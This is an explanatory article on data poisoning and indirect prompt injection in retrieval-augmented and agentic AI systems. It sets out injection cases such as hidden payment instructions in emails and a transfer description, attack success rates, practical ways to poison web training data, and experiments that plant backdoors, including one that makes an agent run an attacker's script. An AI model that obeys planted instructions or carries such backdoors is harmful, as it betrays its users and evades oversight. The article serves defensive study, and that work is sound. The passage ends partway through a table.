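# Data poisoning and hostile content in retrieval-augmented and agentic AI systems

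## How outside text reaches a language model

Data poisoning means adding or altering data that an AI system will learn from or look up, to change how the system behaves. Indirect prompt injection is a related attack in which someone plants instructions in content that a language model reads as data, so that the model does something its user did not ask for. Both attacks are possible because language models take in a lot of text from strangers. Developers train them on web pages that anyone can publish, companies connect them to document collections that many people can edit, and users have them read email that anyone can send.

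### Training, retrieval and tools

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again to get the next token. The context window is the sequence the model reads at each step. The probabilities depend only on the context window and the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

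Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over mostly public text and adjusts the weights so that each token that really came next becomes more probable. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training pushes down the quantity

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This sum does not include who wrote a document or whether it is true, so a false page raises the probability of its own wording just as a true one does. The later stages of training, called post-training, turn the resulting text predictor into an assistant or agent using example conversations, ratings of answers and rewards for completed tasks.

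The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so developers often supply recent or private information at the moment of the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches documents from a collection, the reference corpus, and then gives them to the model together with the question. Typically the software cuts the documents into passages, and a separate model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works as a direction in space. Passages on similar subjects get similar directions. The question gets an embedding too, and the system compares it with each passage by a similarity score, commonly the cosine of the angle between the two:

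s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Top-k retrieval then copies the k passages with the highest scores, perhaps five or ten, into the context window. The score measures only how close a passage is to the question, so it does not indicate whether the passage is correct or who wrote it.

An agent also takes actions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that the term "agent" has no settled definition and uses it broadly to mean a system that pursues a goal for its user with external tools. The model produces a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to carry out an action or fetch data. The software runs the call and appends the result to the context window. The model then reads the longer sequence and produces either another call or a final answer.

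Suppose a company has an office assistant of this type, which reads emails from suppliers and can pay invoices. A clerk asks it to go through the inbox and pay whatever is due. The assistant makes one tool call to open the messages, another to look up a supplier's record, and a third to make a payment. An attacker controls one email in that inbox but has no password or access to the company's software. Security engineers would call the email a source, a place where an attacker can influence the system, and the payment tool a sink, a capability that does harm when influenced. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) points out that an attack needs both. The assistant is useful to the clerk because it connects the two.

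### Where outsiders can write

Outside text can first reach a language model through its training corpus. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) list web crawls, code repositories, forums and human-written instruction examples among the sources, so anyone from a website owner to a contractor who rates answers can contribute. They distinguish deliberate poisoning from passive contamination, in which outdated facts and private details get in by accident. Poisoned text has no effect until a developer collects it, trains a model on it and deploys that model. The effect then lasts as long as the model's weights, even if the original page is deleted. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that some incidents require retraining the model or withdrawing it. Poisoning may also create a backdoor, a behaviour learned in training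 that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The output or action that the model then produces is called the payload. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests that don't contain the trigger.

Planting text in the reference corpus takes less patience than poisoning training data. Who can do it depends on the system. A RAG service that searches the open web can retrieve pages that anyone has published, while a company's internal collection may contain customer tickets, shared notes and supplier PDFs filed by employees. A planted document can affect answers once the software has indexed it and a user asks a question close enough to bring it into the top k results. It continues to affect answers to such questions, for all users, until someone removes it and updates the index. The model doesn't need retraining because its weights never changed.

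At run time, anyone whose text a tool might return can get that text into the context window, and this can be a surprisingly large group. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test on the assistant of a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They put their text in the description field of a €0.02 transfer. When the recipient later asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the record, and the stranger's words entered the context along with the amounts. The account comes from Blue41, a company that sells security for AI agents, and concerns its own client. This kind of attack takes effect as soon as the model reads the text. The text usually disappears when the software discards the context at the end of the session, but the attack's results, such as a completed payment, may remain. An agent that saves notes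 for later sessions can also carry the text forward. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent may go on acting on corrupted memory long after the original source has gone. In that case, the bad memories have to be found and quarantined.

### False information and instructions

The attacker in the invoice example can put a false statement in the email, such as that the supplier now uses a different bank account. The assistant then does what the clerk asked but pays a genuine invoice to the wrong person. The email can also contain a command telling the assistant to make a payment nobody owes, which changes the task itself rather than a fact the task depends on.

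An invoice can contain a hostile command or a false statement about account details, and the two need different defences. Much of the research on prompt injection aims at instruction-data separation, which means that a model can use content supplied as data without following instructions in it. A system with perfect separation would ignore the command but still pay the wrong account because of the false statement, since taking account details from an invoice is part of the job. Only a check against something the attacker does not control, such as the supplier's existing record or a telephone call, would catch the false statement.

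Real attacks mix instructions with false information. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found an email very similar to the invoice example. Its hidden text told the recipient's AI to add a change in the vendor's payment details, so the instruction was meant to produce a false statement. OpenAI describes a 2025 email, reported by outside researchers, in which false information serves as a command. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring project and falsely claims that the assistant already has authority to retrieve employee profiles and submit them for checking. In testing, the attack succeeded half the time when the user asked ChatGPT for deep research on that day's emails about a new-employee process. OpenAI concludes that detecting a well-written injection becomes the same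 problem as detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context.

### One stream of tokens

A language model receives a clerk's request and a supplier's email as parts of one sequence, along with the developer's standing instructions and the model's own earlier output. Developers mark the parts with role tags, special tokens that label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. They also train the model to use information in tool text without following instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that the tags do not reliably keep these roles separate inside the model.

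Ye and colleagues studied how role tags and writing style affect a language model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to infer the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same every time, the probe could pick up only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that they were reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all tags and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. Style therefore affected the result more than the tags did, and an attacker can choose the style of the text they write. These figures come from a single conversation,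 though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in several models for user-style text inside tool tags.

Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and if a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), illustrates the resemblance with a recruitment system. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats the candidate's data as an instruction.

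He then argues that the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a complete remedy. With a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's input separately as a value, which the database engine can never interpret as a command. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and only predicts the next token. Training a model to prioritise its instructions, or marking the data for it, makes a successful attack less likely but does not create a separate channel for data. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

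He suggests calling the model an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of using the SQL comparison. A confused deputy is a program with privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The office assistant fits this description because it has the company's authority to pay, and the attacker, who has none, uses that authority through the email. On this view, the designer should assume that the model will sometimes be wrong about who is giving orders, and limit the consequences. This argument concerns the inside of the model, and the software around it can still keep records that the token stream lacks. It can store provenance, a record of where data came from and what has been done to it since, or attach a taint label, which travels with a value and marks it as derived from an untrusted source. The payment tool could then reject an account number with such a label, however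 the model had interpreted the email.

### Attack success rates and repeated tries

Researchers usually measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two shares can differ greatly. Anthropic reports both in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. In a test on coding tasks, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, and 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success.

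A low rate per attempt offers limited comfort when attempts are cheap. If each one succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

since (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that all of them fail. Suppose a malicious email fools the office assistant 1% of the time. One email will probably fail, 69 emails give the attacker an even chance, and 100 give about 63%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the same formula as a baseline for judging whether an attacker that learns from its failures does better than one that simply repeats its first move.

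Measured results are often higher or lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for a late-2025 model in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with one the attacker could revise over up to 64 attempts. The table compares these figures, and Anthropic's figures for a competitor's model, with the rates expected if attempts were independent.

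| Model and source | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (*BrowseSafe++*) | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 (*BrowseSafe++*) | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 (*BrowseSafe++*) | 0.59% | 64 | 32% | 95.41% |

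Results fall below the formula when some cases are much easier to attack than others. The value of p is then an average over easy and hard cases, and extra attempts on the hard ones mostly fail. In an extreme example, Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 on computer use, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, again with 200 attempts per scenario. If attempts were independent, that rate would break about nine of the 14 scenarios, but every success came from the same scenario. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which presents data from a public prompt injection challenge, shows a similar unevenness among attackers. Teams that eventually beat a text classifier had needed 89 earlier submissions on average, with a spread of 426. With a single constant p, the spread would be about as large as the average.

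Results exceed the formula's prediction when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test, so later attempts draw on earlier ones. The last two rows of the table show how much this can add. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, likewise find that models that look robust against known attacks are still vulnerable to a more capable attacker that searches for new ones.

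A success rate from a test does not convert directly into a probability of harm. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually cannot practise on the system they mean to attack, and that each further attempt raises the chance of detection. A company that notices the first few strange invoices, for example, may block the sender before the hundredth arrives. But an attacker who puts one text on a public web page gets a new attempt with every agent that reads it. OpenAI reports success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 0.05% for automated attacks typed in by a user and 3.77% for instructions hidden in content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that these rates measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, and that the chance of a breach at any one company depends on what its agent reads and what it has permission to do.

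## How poisoned text gets into training data

Poisoned text from the web enters a training set only if someone puts it on a page, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) fetches the page while the text is still there, and the developer's filters keep it. Most early research on poisoning skipped these steps and assumed the attacker could already alter the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways an outsider with little money could poison a training set.

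### Buying expired domains

Maintainers of large image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and could raise copyright and privacy problems. People who train on the dataset download each picture from its address, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. But a domain name's registration expires if its owner stops paying, and anyone can then register it. The new owner can put any picture at the old address, and people who later download the dataset will get that picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later downloader see different content at the same address.

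Researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, expired domains had hosted 0.71% of the images, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05%. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images), or of a similar list called COYO-700M, for $60 a year. Older lists were generally more vulnerable because more of their domains had expired. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to compile.

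The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the purchase. To find out how many do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of a picture. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each picture they wanted a model to mislabel, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model trained on the altered copy gave 60% of the target pictures the wrong label the researchers had chosen.

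Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used this attack in practice. In one smaller dataset, a single domain had changed both its owner and its images, but it belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements. After the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that reveals any later change.

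### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and offers regular copies of the whole encyclopedia instead, so developers train on those. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so vandalism made at a random time will rarely be in a copy. But if a false statement is on the page when the copying software reaches it, it stays in that copy permanently, even after a volunteer repairs the live article. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for making such an edit just before the page is copied.

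The timing was easy to predict. When they did their study, the copying of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace, so the previous copy showed roughly when each article would come up in the next one:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the start time of the current copy, and the bracket is the time the previous copy took to reach article i. Allowing for errors in both steps, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get within an hour of the right moment on average. About 32% of the edits that volunteers reverted had stayed up for longer than an hour.

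An attacker has to edit a page before it is copied, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would get into the copy if they were timed to balance these two risks. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one. The researchers based these figures on edit histories and made no edits themselves. The figures don't account for limits on rapid editing or bans on abusive users, which would probably stop anyone from altering Wikipedia on that scale.

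### Posting comments on ordinary pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how attackers could poison this web data through comments. Many websites let visitors post comments, so a bot can add text to pages that its operator does not own.

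Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the probability that text planted in this way reaches the final training set. It multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the text has passed the stages before it:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

P(injectable) is the share of crawled pages on which the attacker can post. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.

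P(captured | injectable) is the share of planted comments that remain after software extracts a page's main text, removing menus and code. To measure this, the researchers replaced the real comments in stored copies of pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The extraction software kept 71.9% of these.

For the last probability, they ran the pages through the filters that the makers of Dolma 3 had used. Rules about features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. A check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a classifier that scores the quality of writing kept 47.1% of the rest:

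P(not filtered | captured, injectable) = 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So about 0.13% of attempts succeed. An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the training set has to try n/P(included) pages on average. Graf and colleagues use n = 250 because earlier experiments planted a backdoor in pretrained models with about that many documents. This gives 250/0.0013, or about 190,000 pages. The table shows rounded counts of those pages at each stage.

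| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages tried | | 190,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| Page passes the rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| Page passes the English check | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the attempts fail immediately because the page has no comments, so the bot would have to post only about 6,500 times. But the 3.4% figure overstates how many pages the bot could use, because it includes sites that require an account. In a separate count from the same crawl, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. An attacker limited to such pages would have to try about 820,000 pages to post the same number of comments.

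Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes. That comparison assumes an attacker who tries to poison every page in the crawl, but an attacker who needs 250 documents does not have to do that.

The filters removed most pages, whether or not they were poisoned. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. The filters judge each document as a whole, so a short comment under a long article probably makes little difference. The researchers also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but this did not significantly improve the survival rate.

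### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to programmatic advertisements, which software sells by auction when a reader opens the page. Anyone can buy this advertising space on thousands of sites without asking their owners, but they found that the text of these advertisements does not get past the capture stage.

Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts, so the advertising auction never takes place and the advertising slots stay empty. The researchers examined more than a million slots on 330,567 stored pages and found no text advertisements, and 92.9% of the slots were just placeholders.

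Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the ad slots then filled, but 75.9% of slots held a frame from another website. Browsers isolate such frames from the surrounding page for security, and their text did not reach the crawler's copy. Another 5.6% of slots added text to the page itself, but only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code. Because text placed in an ad slot would almost never be captured, buying more advertisements would not help. This result does not cover sponsored articles, which publishers approve and place in the page themselves.

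### What the comment estimate leaves out

Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own local copies of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages they found with comments. They avoided real websites because posting there could have harmed the sites and their users. Their 3.4% estimate therefore does not account for spam filters or moderators, which might block or delete a comment before a crawler arrives, and they acknowledge that it may be too high as a result.

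The filtering figure comes from a single open pipeline. Large AI laboratories use their own crawlers and filters, and outsiders cannot test whether a planted comment would survive those filters. A laboratory that removed all comments before training would block this attack completely, and one that had another model rewrite its pages would change what survives. But an attacker could do better than 0.13% by choosing pages on subjects or in languages where the filters are weak. The 190,000 figure is therefore a rough guide to the work needed to attack a developer with a pipeline like Dolma 3's.

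### Who might poison training data

Vandals damage Wikipedia for amusement, and some have enjoyed corrupting chatbots too. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours because trolls got it to post offensive tweets. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) gives this as an early example of data poisoning. The paper also discusses troll farms, which produce false content that millions of people see every month. Human readers soon tire of repetitive or obviously invented posts, but a training run processes all of them unless a filter removes them.

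Marketers have a commercial interest in what AI assistants recommend. To test how poisoned comments affect models, Graf and colleagues wrote short texts claiming that one company's products were better than a rival's, such as Citroën's cars compared with Renault's. A marketing agency might want to plant similar text. States can use the same method for propaganda, and researchers have studied the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian news sites, as a possible case. Text from spammers and propagandists can enter training data even if they weren't targeting AI, because crawlers also collect text written to influence people.

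Other people poison data as a protest against companies that collect their work without permission. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) covered an early proposal by researchers at Northwestern University, who suggested that the public could gain bargaining power over technology companies by withholding its data or contributing meaningless or harmful data. An essay in Stuff (2026) compares data poisoning to civil disobedience and older forms of workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls.

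### Protest tools and their effects

Nightshade, the best-known protest tool, was made for artists. It changes an image's pixels so that a model trained on the image learns to associate a word with the wrong thing. *Nightshade* (2023) expresses the hope that such tools will encourage AI developers to license their training data. According to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the image generator Stable Diffusion XL's response to a given prompt. They also cite later studies in which this kind of protection weakened once trainers adapted to it or applied simple processing, such as enlarging the images.

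Newer projects target the crawlers that collect text and code. Nepenthes, a tarpit that a developer released in January 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time and bandwidth. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, supplies crawlers with text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. According to Futurism, a source told the technology news site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage from the movement.

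Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that discussed a specific action against AI. Only 151 of these concerned data poisoning, though this excludes most posts about Nightshade, which the researchers counted as image cloaking. They also tested code samples from Poison Fountain and found that 66.5% contained invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed the filters developed for StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The filters check a file's format but not whether the code is correct. Only 16.4% of tarpit text initially passed a text pipeline, but a trivial formatting change raised this to 91.9%.

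Some of this material has reached real datasets. Zhang and colleagues found 564 different documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that Reddit users had identified as running these tools. They also found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. However, neither they nor the press reports show that a protest tool has changed the behaviour of a deployed model. In the experiments where 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, every poisoned document taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's output contains many unrelated mistakes, so there is no reason to expect a similar number of its documents to have the same effect.

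## What poisoned training data does to a model

The effect of poisoned text on a model depends on the rest of the training data. Thousands of accurate pages contradict a false claim about a well-known city. But if an attacker invents a string of characters that appears nowhere else, the model learns what should follow it only from the poisoned documents.

### How a model learns a rare association

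Suppose 250 documents in a corpus contain an invented string, and the same word follows it every time. The string is the trigger and the word is the payload. For a given context, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data:

p(payload | trigger) = (times the payload follows the trigger) / (times the trigger appears)

Here the result is 250/250, or 1. Adding a billion clean documents changes neither number, because none of them contains the trigger. The formula gives only the probability that training pushes the model towards. The association still has to appear often enough in training for the model to learn it, and later training on clean text may weaken it, because all training text updates the same weights.

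A poisoned model's predictions for text without the trigger stay much as they would have been, because nearly all such text in its training data is clean. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes what the model has learned as a conditional instruction.

Poisoned data can also do damage without a trigger. It can lower the general quality of a model's output, as the makers of Poison Fountain hope to do with faulty code, but a developer is likely to notice because ordinary tests measure this. It can also shift the model's beliefs or preferences on one subject, such as which of two car makers is better. This affects every user who asks about the subject, and few developers test for it. A backdoor acts only when its trigger is present, and its payload can be anything from gibberish to a biased recommendation or a harmful command.

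### 250 documents at every model size

Early experiments on pretraining set the amount of poison as a percentage of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data can plant several kinds of malicious behaviour. One was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, and it appeared to survive post-training. However, they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, while developers normally train larger models on more.

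Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison models of different sizes. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

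To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which comes directly from the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as if each token came from 50 equally likely options. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and counted the attack as a success if it raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the 13B model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600M model.

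The difference between a constant count and a constant percentage is large in practice. If an attack needs a share r of a corpus with D tokens, and the poisoned documents average L tokens, the attacker has to plant

N = r × D / L

documents. In this experiment L was 1,680. At r = 0.1%, an attacker would need about 7,100 documents to poison the 600M model's 12 billion tokens and 155,000 to poison the 13B model's 260 billion. The 250 documents that actually sufficed made up 0.0035% and 0.00016% of those tokens. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, 155,000 documents would mean trying about 119 million pages, compared with 190,000 pages for 250 documents. Even the lower number may flatter the attacker, because the planted comments in that estimate were much shorter than the documents in the experiment.

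In a cheaper set of experiments, Souly and colleagues more directly separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their percentage. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Strings that looked similar to the trigger did not cause the switch. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of texts it processes before each weight update. The researchers suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates. When they stopped adding poison and trained on clean text, the success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they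 had mixed in the poison.

Gibberish is a convenient payload for research because researchers can observe it during pretraining, before the model can hold a conversation. An attacker could use it to make a model fail on chosen phrases, but for little else. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through post-training, and they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They also did not establish whether 250 documents can teach a model more complicated behavior than producing gibberish, such as taking a particular action as an agent.

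### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed poison from pretraining to a working agent. They pretrained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of the open-weight Qwen3 family. They trained each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The researchers then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through its command line. They trained the models first to imitate more than 140,000 example responses, then on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on 200 command-line tasks with rewards for correct results.

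The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The phrase the model learns in pretraining is fixed, but the attacker can change what the command does at any time by replacing the script. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent's output contained the command. They did not run the commands, but a second model judged that almost all of those it checked would have worked.

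They wrote two kinds of poisoned document. One kind demonstrated the behaviour in an imitation conversation, where the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The other stated a rule in prose, for example in a note about a software change that mentioned the command as the normal step for a certain folder. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had used demonstrations, which one might expect to work better because they look more like the situation in which the agent will later act.

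The researchers also compared two triggers. One was a run of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page or support ticket. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". The experiment used invented paths, but such paths could occur naturally on machines at the AI company Anthropic, so an attacker would not need to plant anything once the agent was in use.

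The table gives results after all post-training. In the first three columns of results, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 sampled responses contained the command. The last column gives the share of individual responses that contained it.

| Trigger and type of document | 0.6B, any of 32 | 1.7B, any of 32 | 4B, any of 32 | 4B, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, stated rule | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
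| File path, demonstration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, stated rule | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string, demonstration | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues chose the any-of-32 measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker may need only one success. For one user making one request, the single-response rate is more informative. By that measure, the file-path backdoor in the 4B model still works about half the time, while the rare string works less than once in 50 tries.

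If the 32 responses were independent, a 1.8% chance of success for each would give about a 44% chance of at least one success. The measured 10.5% is much lower, so the successes must cluster on a minority of prompts. An attacker who planted the rare string in a single document could therefore fail repeatedly with the same request, and reaching different requests would help more than repeating one.

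Stating the rule worked far better than demonstrating it. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a response pattern, which clean example conversations in post-training can overwrite. A stated rule may instead teach the model something false about which command a situation calls for, and post-training shows the agent how to use commands without correcting the error. This hypothesis also fits the timing, since the backdoors were weak right after pretraining and mostly emerged when the model learned the format of agent conversations. Even if it is wrong, the result is a problem for data filtering, because a filter can look for imitation conversations far more easily than for a false sentence in technical prose.

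Some of the large gap between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, may come from the test requests, which also differed. The file-path prompts were requests to set something up. The paper's example is a request to use a remote setup script, and a command that downloads and runs a script is close to what such a user wants. The researchers tested the rare string on unrelated tasks, such as checking log files, and deliberately removed requests to download or install anything. The control tests without a trigger used general command-line prompts and these unrelated tasks, so they do not show how the poisoned agent would handle a setup request with another company's name in the path.

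Other checks link the behaviour to the poison. Models trained without poison never produced the command, even on prompts containing the triggers. After post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to the control prompts. The file-path trigger worked just as well on paths that had not appeared in the poison. At 4B, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so these benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor.

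### Smaller doses of the command backdoor

The poison in Hu and colleagues' main experiment made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 100 million tokens. That is roughly 500,000 documents at the average length in their smaller runs, far more than the 250 that produced gibberish, so they repeated the attack at lower doses with the rare string and the 4B model. After post-training, any-of-32 success was 20.0% at the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The single-response rate with 2,500 documents was 0.07%. Each figure comes from one training run, and the researchers attribute the slight rise at the lowest dose to chance.

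Chance also makes it hard to tell how the number of poisoned documents needed changes with model size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a training set that grew with the model, a 0.6B model reached 0.6%, a 1.7B model 20.8% and a 4B model 0.8%. The 1.7B result is higher than the 4.0% average at that size in the main experiment, where the models were trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents. Three 1.7B runs of the main experiment with the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

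The success rate was zero in all five runs with 250 documents, which covered both triggers. This is consistent with the gibberish result. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The payload was also more complicated, and the backdoor had to survive post-training. But 250 documents is not a general threshold for poisoning a model. An attacker who wants a reliable command backdoor appears to need many more, at least for models and training methods like these.

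### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

The command backdoor became stronger as models grew, but Graf and colleagues, who studied poisoned comments, found that preferences became weaker. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short passages favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations about safety and general topics.

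They measured the preference by giving each model pairs of answers, identical except for two swapped names, and checking which answer the model assigned the higher probability. The table shows how much the poison raised the share of cases in which the model favoured the attacker's company, compared with a clean model of the same size. Poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens. The last column divides the effect after fine-tuning by the effect before it.

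| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 150M | +20.1 points | +5.6 points | 28% |
| 260M | +19.6 points | +4.9 points | 25% |
| 709M | +20.7 points | +0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3B | +19.0 points | +2.6 points | 14% |

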